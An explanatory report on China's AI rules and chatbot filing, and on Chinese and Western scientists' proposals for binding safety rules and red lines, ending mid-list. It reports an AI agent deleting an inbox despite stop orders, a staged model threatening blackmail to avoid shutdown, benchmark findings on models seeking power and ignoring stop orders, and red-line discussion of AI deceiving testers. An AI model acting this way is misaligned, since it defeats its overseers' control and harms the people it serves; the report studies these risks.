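# Mandatory AI Safety and Ethics Rules in China and International Cooperation on Catastrophic AI Risk

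## How China makes AI rules, and who argues for stricter ones

China was among the first countries to adopt binding national rules for artificial intelligence. Since March 2022 its regulators have required companies to register recommendation feeds, then deepfake tools, then chatbots, and they test most chatbots before the public can use them. These rules deal mainly with what AI systems tell and show people, but a group of well-placed Chinese scientists and policy scholars worry that advanced AI could escape human control. Several of them want safety and ethics requirements that are binding on companies in China and agreed between countries. President Xi Jinping also called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute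 (MIRI), an American group that warns against building superintelligence.

Three terms in this debate are easy to confuse. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of basic institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that helps someone develop a dangerous pathogen. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing the ability to decide its own future. The Beijing scientist Zeng Yi gave an example in a 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, saying that a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) might see humans as humans see ants. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, for example because it has switched off the software monitoring it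 and copied itself to machines its developer cannot reach. Loss of control could lead to a catastrophe, but so could a person who uses a fully obedient model to do harm.

### From laws to pledges

Some Chinese policy documents on AI have the force of law and others have no legal force, and it is often hard to tell which from the title. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee make laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, makes administrative regulations. Ministries and bodies of similar rank make rules in their own fields. For AI, the most important of these bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services. A lower-ranking text may not contradict a higher-ranking one, and a procedure called "recording and review" enforces this, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023*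 (2023) explains.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee; the President signs | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law | Fines, confiscation, suspension; prosecution for crimes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council; the Premier signs | Network data security regulations | Much the same penalties, within the limits of the laws |
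| Ministry rule | CAC and other departments, often jointly | 2023 measures on generative AI | Penalties under the laws above; otherwise a warning, a correction order or suspension of the service |
| Mandatory standard | State standards authorities | Labelling method for AI-generated content | The firm may not offer a product or service that falls short |
| Recommended standard | State standards authorities, from drafts by technical committees | Safety requirements for generative AI | No direct penalty, but possible trouble with regulators |
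| Guidance document | Ministries, expert committees, standards committees | 2021 ethical norms for AI | No penalty |
| Company pledge | Firms, usually through an industry body | Safety commitments of Chinese AI developers | Embarrassment |

Ministries issue most of China's AI-specific rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers for the firm Han Kun, describes a series of departmental rules and lesser documents that rest on the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. China has no general AI law, though scholars and officials have discussed one for years. The piecemeal approach is deliberate. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Chinese officials call it "small, fast, flexible", meaning that regulators issue a narrow rule quickly, reuse its tools in the next one and leave much of the detail to technical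 standards, which companies help to shape. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar, gave a similar account in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (I-AIIG, 2026), a transcript from Xue's institute. Xue adds that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless the public interest is in clear danger.

The lower instruments can matter more than their legal rank suggests. TC260, the committee that writes national cybersecurity and AI safety standards, designed its draft standard on generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology*, both for companies to assess themselves and as a reference for the authorities that oversee them. A company may be legally free to disregard a recommended standard, but doing so is much harder if the official who decides on its product refers to the same standard.

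### The rules on public AI services

China's first major AI rule grew out of a dispute over news feeds. In 2017 the Communist Party turned against ByteDance, whose apps used algorithms to decide which news each user saw, and officials began looking for ways to control such algorithms. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces how this led to the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. The regulation requires platforms to intervene manually in their lists of hot topics so that the lists reflect government priorities. After a public outcry over the conditions of food delivery workers, the drafters added protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. The regulation also bars excessive price discrimination and gives users the right to turn off personalised recommendations.

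The regulation also created the algorithm registry, a government database that later rules have used repeatedly. Submitting an algorithm or model to the regulator is called *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing". Services must file if they have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which broadly means they could influence what many people think or do. The developer must disclose how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including the datasets, and must assess the algorithm's security.

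The deep synthesis rules came next. In force since January 2023, they cover text, images, voice and video that software generates or alters. Providers must label such content where it could mislead the public, check users' real names and prevent fake news. Sheehan notes that the timing was unlucky, since regulators finished the text five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC decided that rules written for deepfakes were inadequate for chatbots and published a new draft in April 2023. That draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that perhaps no chatbot could meet.

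The final version was milder. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July, call for effective steps to improve accuracy. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. They must also guard against discrimination, protect personal data and correct their models when illegal content gets through. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. The measures set no fines of their own, but a firm that breaks them faces penalties under existing laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue warnings, public criticism and correction orders, and can suspend the service if the firm refuses to make corrections or the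 case is serious.

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and run it internally without filing it under these measures. The exemption makes sense for controlling public content, since the public can't use such a model, but it makes less sense for preventing a catastrophic loss of control, because a model could deceive its developers or escape their control before any public release.

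### One chatbot's route through filing

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the fullest account of what happens when a company wants to open a chatbot to everyone in China. Its author, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, studied official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, and the procedure kept changing, so the route below is typical but can vary.

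The company first files its algorithm with the central CAC, which is largely a formality. It then files the generative model itself with the CAC's provincial office, which is much harder. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Officials established the second filing in practice first, and it has little basis in the wording of the 2023 measures, which only refer back to the older algorithm registry.

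The company tests its own model for the second filing. TC260 set out how in its February 2024 document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The company asks the chatbot thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects, and according to Sheehan, at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". The training data goes through a similar screening. The company then submits its assessment report, along with the user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.

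Officials then test the chatbot. The company opens test accounts for the provincial office, which may test the model or, by some accounts, only forward the papers to Beijing. If the testers object to the answers, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it, repeating this as often as needed. Once the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to its public list, and the company can launch. An app that only uses another company's filed model just has to register with the local office. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Companies remain in contact with the regulator after launch, and the CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. One against the misuse of AI applications began in April 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

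Bit Wise reports that scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that regulators made the filing work like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence in Bit Wise supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. A company cannot formally fail, but it may have to repeat the process for a long time while its product stays offline. In the early days some firms waited several months, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

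The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, plus 955 apps that had registered by the simpler route, according to the CAC's regular notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Officials test mostly for content and public order. Sheehan mentions questions on "incitement to subvert state power" and on age discrimination, and all the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise expected content security to come first. The American translators of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements* likewise point to its guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. The document does tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, but this is a general instruction, not a test that a dangerous model would fail. Still, Chinese regulators can examine a model before its public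 release and keep it offline, and Bit Wise suggests that this power could one day be used to govern frontier risks as well. Regulators would need different tests, applied earlier, while a model is still inside the company.

### The researchers and their institutions

The people who argue for such a shift have government ties, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe for most of them in their 2025 study for Carnegie. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species" and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee, which issued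 the 2021 ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. He also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which makes recommendations on domestic AI policy and hosts international conferences.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council and signed the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Singer and colleagues describe it as working like a safety institute for the city, and it appears to evaluate Chinese models.

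Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and has the strongest diplomatic credentials of the group. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu now at Tsinghua, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Carnegie study mentions no government post for Zhang, whose main tie to the state is his university. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, is not a government body, but it has worked on frontier risks with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

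These ties help the researchers get heard in Beijing but also create some distrust of them in Washington. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treats Chinese experts' appearances abroad as part of a campaign to set global standards. Even so, a scientist may sincerely fear that AI could cause human extinction while also being useful to a government that wants influence over the rules.

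### CnAISDA, China's answer to the safety institutes

There is similar ambiguity about the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which several of these people built together. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, which China attended. Other countries followed, but it remained unclear who would represent China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) raised this question days before the Paris summit in February 2025, when groups in Beijing and Shanghai had already been competing for the role for months. CnAISDA debuted on the sidelines of that summit as a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one group.

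CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Fu announced that the network had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government backed it. In June 2025 they found no separate staff, research teams or budget. By comparison, the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website existed only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

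CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members test models, but the network does not, and it imposes no requirements on developers. Its launch document went further, calling for scientific agreement on red lines, which are things AI must never do or become able to do, and for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts' concern is genuine, but that the government backed them mostly because it wanted a seat in international talks. That goal has become harder to achieve because the United States has put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its list of organisations subject to export restrictions.

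## Zeng Yi and Xue Lan's case to the US Senate panel of April 2026

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, whom MIRI lists among CnAISDA's leaders, put their case to an American audience on the evening of 29 April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them to a public discussion on Capitol Hill about whether AI threatens human survival and how countries could respond together. They joined from China, where it was already 30 April, the date that Chinese accounts give. The other guests were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal. The discussion had no legal force, but it came shortly before a planned summit between President Trump and Xi. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, published the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

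Sanders first asked whether the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton exaggerates when he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Tegmark thought the risk was much higher than 20 percent, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acts. Zeng agreed that the danger is real but gave no number.

### Why Zeng puts safety before capability

Zeng and Xue had both signed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Zeng told Sanders that there is still no scientific evidence that such a system would be safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and no practical way to make it so. His argument doesn't depend on a numerical estimate of the risk, because it requires developers to show that a superintelligence would be safe without requiring critics to show that it would kill anyone.

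Sanders then asked how AI could slip out of human control. Zeng said it depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can tell when and how to step in. With early chatbots, a person read the output and decided what to do with it. Newer systems increasingly act by themselves. People can take a decision back if they notice in time that something has gone wrong, but Zeng doubts they will, because the systems work too fast and their behaviour is becoming harder to interpret.

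Krueger gave a low-stakes example of a researcher at Meta who asked an AI agent to tidy an email inbox. The agent started deleting everything and continued after several orders to stop. The researcher saw the problem at once, so noticing a problem is not always enough to stop it. Tegmark described an experiment in which a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down, found evidence in the company's email that the executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it. The experimenters had staged the situation. Both cases show a system acting against the wishes of the people in charge, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen or how far it could go.

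Zeng had been making much of this argument since 2023. According to MIRI, he signed the letter that Tegmark organised that year. In June 2023 he wrote an essay for the newspaper Global Times, which was also published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. He distinguished two routes to extinction. In the long term, a superintelligence might compete with humans for resources. In the short term, a system that does not understand life or death could make a fatal error that nobody foresees, or exploit human hostility and prejudice. He considered the short-term danger more urgent.

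Zeng had made the same argument to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023. In *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the text of his briefing, he said that humanity had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, he also said that current AI cannot be trusted as a responsible agent in human decisions because it processes information without understanding it. On Sanders's panel, he applied this point to nuclear weapons and said there was no reason to let AI decide whether to use them.

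He concludes that safety has to come before capability. He put this most directly in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He said that developers should not lower a model's guardrails out of fear that the guardrails will weaken it, and that it would be better to slow down than to end up in an irreversible situation. He also expects today's main training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer, to fail on a superintelligence.

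Zeng and Krueger disagree about what could work instead. Krueger expects a superintelligence to treat humans much as humans have treated the species they drove to extinction. Zeng thinks that if people learn to treat animals with more compassion, they may be able to teach AI to be "super altruistic" towards humans, who would then be the weaker species. He has had this ambition for a long time. According to a TIME profile (Henshall, 2023), a film he saw as a student made him want to build a robot that can love human beings, and he went on to work on AI modelled on the brain. But his own demand for evidence applies here too. Nobody has shown that more compassionate people would build more compassionate AI, and a deceptive system could imitate compassion for as long as doing so served its goals.

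### The appeal to Gödel and Turing

Zeng also told the panel that mathematics may rule out a 100 percent safe AI. He referred to David Hilbert, who hoped in the 1920s to give mathematics a foundation that was complete (every true statement has a proof), consistent (no proof contradicts another) and decidable (a mechanical procedure can settle whether any statement has a proof). Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms cannot be complete if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

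Turing's result implies that no checker can correctly label every possible program as safe or unsafe. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P in isolation and wipes the computer's disk if P ever stops. The new program is unsafe if P stops and safe if P runs forever, so the checker's label would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every program.

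This only rules out a checker that works for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, for example by checking that a lift's doors stay closed between floors in every state its control software can reach. They can also use a cautious checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. It would reject some safe programs but never approve an unsafe one. Gödel's and Turing's results would not prevent a government from requiring developers to build only systems that pass.

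The real obstacles to proving an AI system safe are practical. Nobody knows how to fully specify what "safe" should mean for a system acting in the open world, and a large model has billions of learned numbers that even its makers can't fully interpret. Any proof would also depend on assumptions about the people and machines around the system that could be wrong. So Zeng is probably right that developers can only aim for as much safety as possible, but this is because of the current state of engineering, which could improve.

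The difference matters for Zeng's wider case because, if superintelligence had to wait for a perfect proof and mathematics ruled one out, the wait would never end. Zeng told Sanders that he is not against powerful AI, so he doesn't want a permanent delay. He asks for a system that is "safe enough", but he did not tell the panel how safe that is or who should decide.

### What ForesightSafety Bench measured

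Zeng's institute has tried to measure how safe current models are. He told the panel that its work had identified 94 classes of threat from AI. He called AI a mirror, saying that each class has a counterpart in human society because AI picks up its bad behaviour from human data.

The 94 classes come from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on which Zeng is the senior author. It groups them under 20 headings in three layers. The first layer covers basic safety, such as refusing to help with crimes and obeying an order to stop. The second covers robots, scientific research, manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The third covers particular sectors, such as healthcare and finance. The team tested 22 American and Chinese models and scored each by the share of cases in which it did something unsafe. Some tests also used five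 "jailbreak" methods, ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards.

The models did best on ordinary harmful content. When the testers asked for it directly, 17 of the 18 models in that comparison gave unsafe answers less than 5 percent of the time. Jailbreaks raised the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4 to 33 percent, but barely affected the Claude models from the American company Anthropic.

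The models did much worse on catastrophic and existential risks, which the team tested by describing scenarios and asking the models how they would respond. Average failure rates ranged from 12 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68 percent for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8. The scenarios covered seeking power, self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, and people becoming so dependent on AI that they stop thinking for themselves. On dependence, 17 of the 22 models failed more than 80 percent of the time.

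| Model | Catastrophic and existential risks, average | Seeking power or escaping control | Ignoring an order to stop | Unsafe robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 13% | 5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29% | 10% | 100% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 50% | 33% | 59% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 68% | 93% | 17% | 68% |

*Share of test cases with an unsafe result, rounded, from Tong and colleagues; lower is better.*

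OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the most puzzling scores. It passed every question about seeking power or escaping control, yet it kept going after every order to stop during a long task. Doubao-Seed-1.8 showed nearly the reverse pattern. A model's answers about loss of control therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether it will stop when told to. The design of the stop-order test may also partly explain these results, since three models from three companies failed it every time.

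The results also call for caution because the team graded the answers on catastrophic risk with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model and one of the models under test. To test whether a model misleads its supervisors on hard problems, the team reused a set of difficult science questions, which may mostly measure how often a model is wrong. Failure rates can't show where bad behaviour comes from, so they don't support Zeng's claim about the mirror. Some of the 94 classes, such as a program copying itself onto other computers, also have no close human equivalent.

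The benchmark also covered Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that the Chinese company DeepSeek optimised for long chains of reasoning. Under jailbreaks, Speciale gave harmful answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary version. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that improving a model's reasoning can make it less safe. On catastrophic risks, however, Speciale failed 37 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary version.

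By November 2026 Zeng was telling Guangming Online, a state news site, that a model can be highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems, citing his team's research. Both findings can be true, because one company's trade-off in one model doesn't prove that every company must make it. If Zeng is right, strict rules would put developers at little disadvantage. If he is wrong, a company that puts safety first may fall behind one that doesn't, and voluntary pledges would offer weak protection.

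### What Zeng would make compulsory

People often connect Zeng with compulsory rules because of a survey he and three colleagues published in April 2023, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*. They asked 566 people in China whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. Overall, 90.81 percent agreed, as did 81 percent of those who worked on large models. Henshall reported the result as the view of the Chinese public, but 92 percent of the respondents had known about large models before taking the online questionnaire, so they were hardly typical. The question also did not specify what the framework would contain or who would enforce it.

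Respondents to Zeng's survey were much less keen on pausing AI training. About 33 percent supported a six-month pause on training either the most powerful models or all large ones, 31 percent opposed a pause and 30 percent thought it would have no effect. Of those who did not support a pause on the most powerful models, 83 percent still wanted the mandatory framework. A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, also found less support for a pause than an American poll did, in which 51 percent of adults were in favour.

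Zeng's own proposals are less precise than the respondents' views. In the June 2023 essay he wrote that developers have an obligation to ensure their systems pose no existential risk, or at least to keep that risk as small as they can. He wanted extreme tests and stress tests, more work on safety solutions that developers would release, and a Global AI Safety Committee open to every country. In the China Daily interview he added a comprehensive assessment of a model's possible hazards and an effective international institution. Global Times ran the essay under a headline calling for urgent global regulation. The essay and the interview describe duties that a law could impose, but neither names an authority, a penalty or a level of danger at which work must stop.

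Most recently, he told Guangming Online that the government should provide safety as a public service, by alerting companies to hidden dangers and helping to fix them. A company could use this service and still be free to ignore the advice. He also wants countries to tell each other about serious safety incidents, so that the same accident doesn't happen in one country after another.

In the Center's survey, some Chinese respondents who opposed a pause or doubted its effect called large models overrated and the fears about them "meaningless". Others said that large models do not lead to real intelligence and that the state should not favor them in its investment. The survey was anonymous, so these opinions cannot be attributed to particular scholars.

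Zeng agrees with the sceptics that current AI has no real understanding. They conclude that such a system can't become a threat to humanity, while he concludes that it is already dangerous because people will trust it with decisions it doesn't comprehend. His argument seems stronger for accidents, which require no intelligence. It does less to answer sceptics who doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive.

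### Xue's diagnosis and his "safe zones"

Xue spoke more about why governments have done so little than about how AI might escape control. Sanders asked him whether countries had come together against AI as they had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that they had tried, through AI summits, UN bodies and regional and bilateral initiatives, but that these efforts were fragmented and not very effective. He gave three reasons: the risks are uncertain, so people may not see them coming; the technology changes much faster than the rules; and rivalry between the leading countries makes it hard for them to design guardrails together.

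Krueger thought the main obstacle was a simpler one, governments' lack of interest and will. He doubted that the United States had ever told China that both countries needed to stop. This would explain why nobody has seriously tried to reach an agreement, and if Krueger is right, greater alarm in Washington and Beijing could bring quick progress. But if Xue is right, an agreement would be difficult even for governments that wanted one, because negotiators would have to agree on what the danger is and keep the agreement up to date as models change.

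Xue responded to the rivalry by proposing "safe zones", areas where the United States and China share an interest and can work together despite their other disputes. He argued that AI safety is one, because no country is safe if another is not. The Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) lists what a safe zone would contain: joint research on safety technology, recognition of each other's standards, technical protocols for making systems work together, and shared monitoring of risks. Xue's own version of his answers, which the institute published a week later, also mentions protocols for emergencies. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer states gain access to AI.

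Shared monitoring would help with the uncertainty, and emergency protocols could be useful until slower rules are in place. Recognising each other's standards, so that a test passed in one country counts in the other, would be harder because China's compulsory tests for chatbots deal mostly with political and social content. American regulators have no reason to accept those tests as evidence of safety. Nothing on the list would stop either country from building a more dangerous model, so the safe zones are much more modest than the statement against superintelligence that Xue had signed six months earlier, and probably easier for governments to accept.

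Neither guest described a Chinese rule against loss of control. When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue cited "agile governance", data protection laws, the measures on generative AI and voluntary company commitments, and admitted that the system had weaknesses. Zeng mentioned new rules on AI companions, issued by ten ministries, that protect children from overly close relationships with chatbots. Chinese companies must follow many of these rules, but the rules would do little about the runaway systems that Sanders had invited the panel to discuss.

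Xue sounded more worried in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily that Pekingnology (2026) translated. He called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk and said it had already begun to appear. He said humanity must retain ultimate control and avoid a stage where AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. He was also less hopeful about the United States, saying there was little reason to expect more from it at present.

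### The reaction in Washington

The panel immediately drew criticism in the United States, much of it about the guests. Fox News, as quoted by Pekingnology, reported that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety would be any country other than the United States setting the global standard. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy and noted that the two Chinese academics had argued for bringing in the United Nations to create guardrails.

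The last point fits their wider views better than it fits what they said that evening. Zeng ended his 2023 briefing by asking the United Nations to play the central role in setting up a framework for AI. On the panel, however, he mentioned that briefing only in passing, and Xue named UN bodies among the efforts that had achieved too little.

Earlier in the discussion, Krueger said that people constantly tell him China would carry on if the United States stopped. He called this a "myth of inevitability", because nobody had tested it by making a serious offer. Xue denied that the two countries were in a race. He said that companies from other countries could still overtake today's leaders, and that the contest that matters is over who can build models that are both good and safe. This is true in principle but unlikely to persuade American officials, who see that most of the leading companies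 are in the United States and China. Xue himself said in July that perhaps only these two countries have the resources to develop the largest models.

Tegmark gave a better answer. He said that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that launching a nuclear attack would be suicide for his own country. The winner of a race to superintelligence, he argued, would likewise lose control of the planet to its own machine. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to be overthrown, so each has a reason to hold back and to keep others from going ahead.

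Tegmark's argument only works if both governments believe that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Everyone could see what a nuclear bomb does, but the danger of superintelligence is still disputed, and a government that expects to control it may see a decisive advantage in building it first. The argument also doesn't answer Bessent's complaint, since two countries can fear the same disaster and still fight over who writes the rules. Nobody on the panel brought up Henshall's 2023 point that China's use of AI for mass surveillance and the persecution of minorities was itself limiting cooperation with the United States.

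## Joint proposals by Chinese and Western scientists

Zeng and Xue were working on joint proposals with Western scientists well before the Capitol Hill panel, mostly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started this series of meetings in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the five meetings so far has produced a joint statement. The statements have no legal force, but they ask governments to impose duties on developers, and they describe those duties in more detail than Zeng's essays do.

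### Registration, audits and a third of the budget

The first group met near Oxford shortly before the Bletchley summit. Its full statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called for mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and modified versions. This would also cover models a company runs only internally, which China's filing rules exempt.

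A capability threshold is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before its developer has trained it. When the group met again in Beijing in March 2024, it proposed registering training runs too, with thresholds for either capability or computing power. A developer can estimate computing power before training with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since distillation can give a small model some of the abilities of a much larger one.

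The Oxford group also wanted independent auditors to examine frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. These predictions are useful because if a model behaves very differently from what its developer predicted, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand it, even if it has done no harm yet.

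If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. This is feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers but close to impossible for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so checks before release matter far more for open-weight models. The group wanted developers of the most advanced models to show regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their systems would not cross the red lines.

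The scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic safety research in at least the same proportion. Much would depend on what counts as safety spending, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer in some ways and a better product.

The Chinese text is a little stronger than the English one. In the English version, developers "should" demonstrate safety to the regulators' satisfaction, while in the Chinese version they must prove it to get the regulators' approval, which is close to a licence. The English version also states that AI "may" pose an existential risk, while in the Chinese version the signatories believe it will.

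### The five red lines of Beijing

The Oxford group had called for red lines without specifying them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced at the Beijing meeting, lists five. The scientists left the tests for breaches to later work, so the last column of the table below gives examples of how an authority might detect a breach.

| Red line | What the scientists would forbid | How a regulator might tell |
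|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | AI able to copy or improve itself, or create an equal or stronger AI, without explicit human approval and assistance | See whether it can start a working copy on an isolated network; search company logs for training runs that nobody approved |
| Power seeking | AI that takes actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence | Look for money, accounts or access rights that its task did not require |
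| Assisting weapon development | AI that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention | Compare how people perform on harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model |
| Cyberattacks | AI able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Let it attack a replica of a real network and estimate the damage |
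| Deception | AI able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | Compare its behaviour under obvious testing with its behaviour when it seems to be unobserved |

Most of these lines limit a system's abilities, but the one on power seeking limits its behavior. A regulator can enforce a limit on abilities before anyone gets hurt, but the limit may also prohibit a system that has never misbehaved. The other lines depend on the one on deception, because a model that can fool its testers could pass every other test in the table. The deception line is probably also the hardest to check, since a model that deceives successfully would look the same as an honest one.

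The Beijing group proposed that developers should have to demonstrate "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the lines, using rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The group also proposed an international audit to check whether a country's AI regulations met global standards. A country that fell short would lose access to global markets, so a Chinese or American company could lose foreign customers because its government's rules were too weak.

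The signatories included the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, though their signatures committed neither company to anything. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who took part, reported "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). But people who accept an invitation to such a meeting probably already share its concerns. Participants in a later, broader discussion in Athens in 2025 agreed less. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups the ideas from that meeting under seven headings, including human rights and children's safety, and notes that the specific red lines did not have the participants' full consensus.

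### Zeng's criticism of the list

Zeng signed the Beijing statement but, with Guan and colleagues, criticized its five red lines in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. The paper calls them somewhat "ad hoc" because no theory explains why the list includes these five and not others.

Zeng and his co-authors argue for red lines in case everything else fails. Most existing AI laws deal with specific harms, such as breaches of privacy, and efforts to give AI good values only help while the system works as intended. They therefore want red lines to be external limits that still hold when a system's internal safeguards have broken down. They contrast this approach, which presumes distrust of advanced AI, with the hope that humans and AI can live in harmony, but they think both are necessary.

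They divide an AI catastrophe into three phases. Something triggers a failure, the system starts to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. Rules can filter out dangerous triggers, help people react quickly to a failure, or slow the spread of the damage. From this they derive four red lines:

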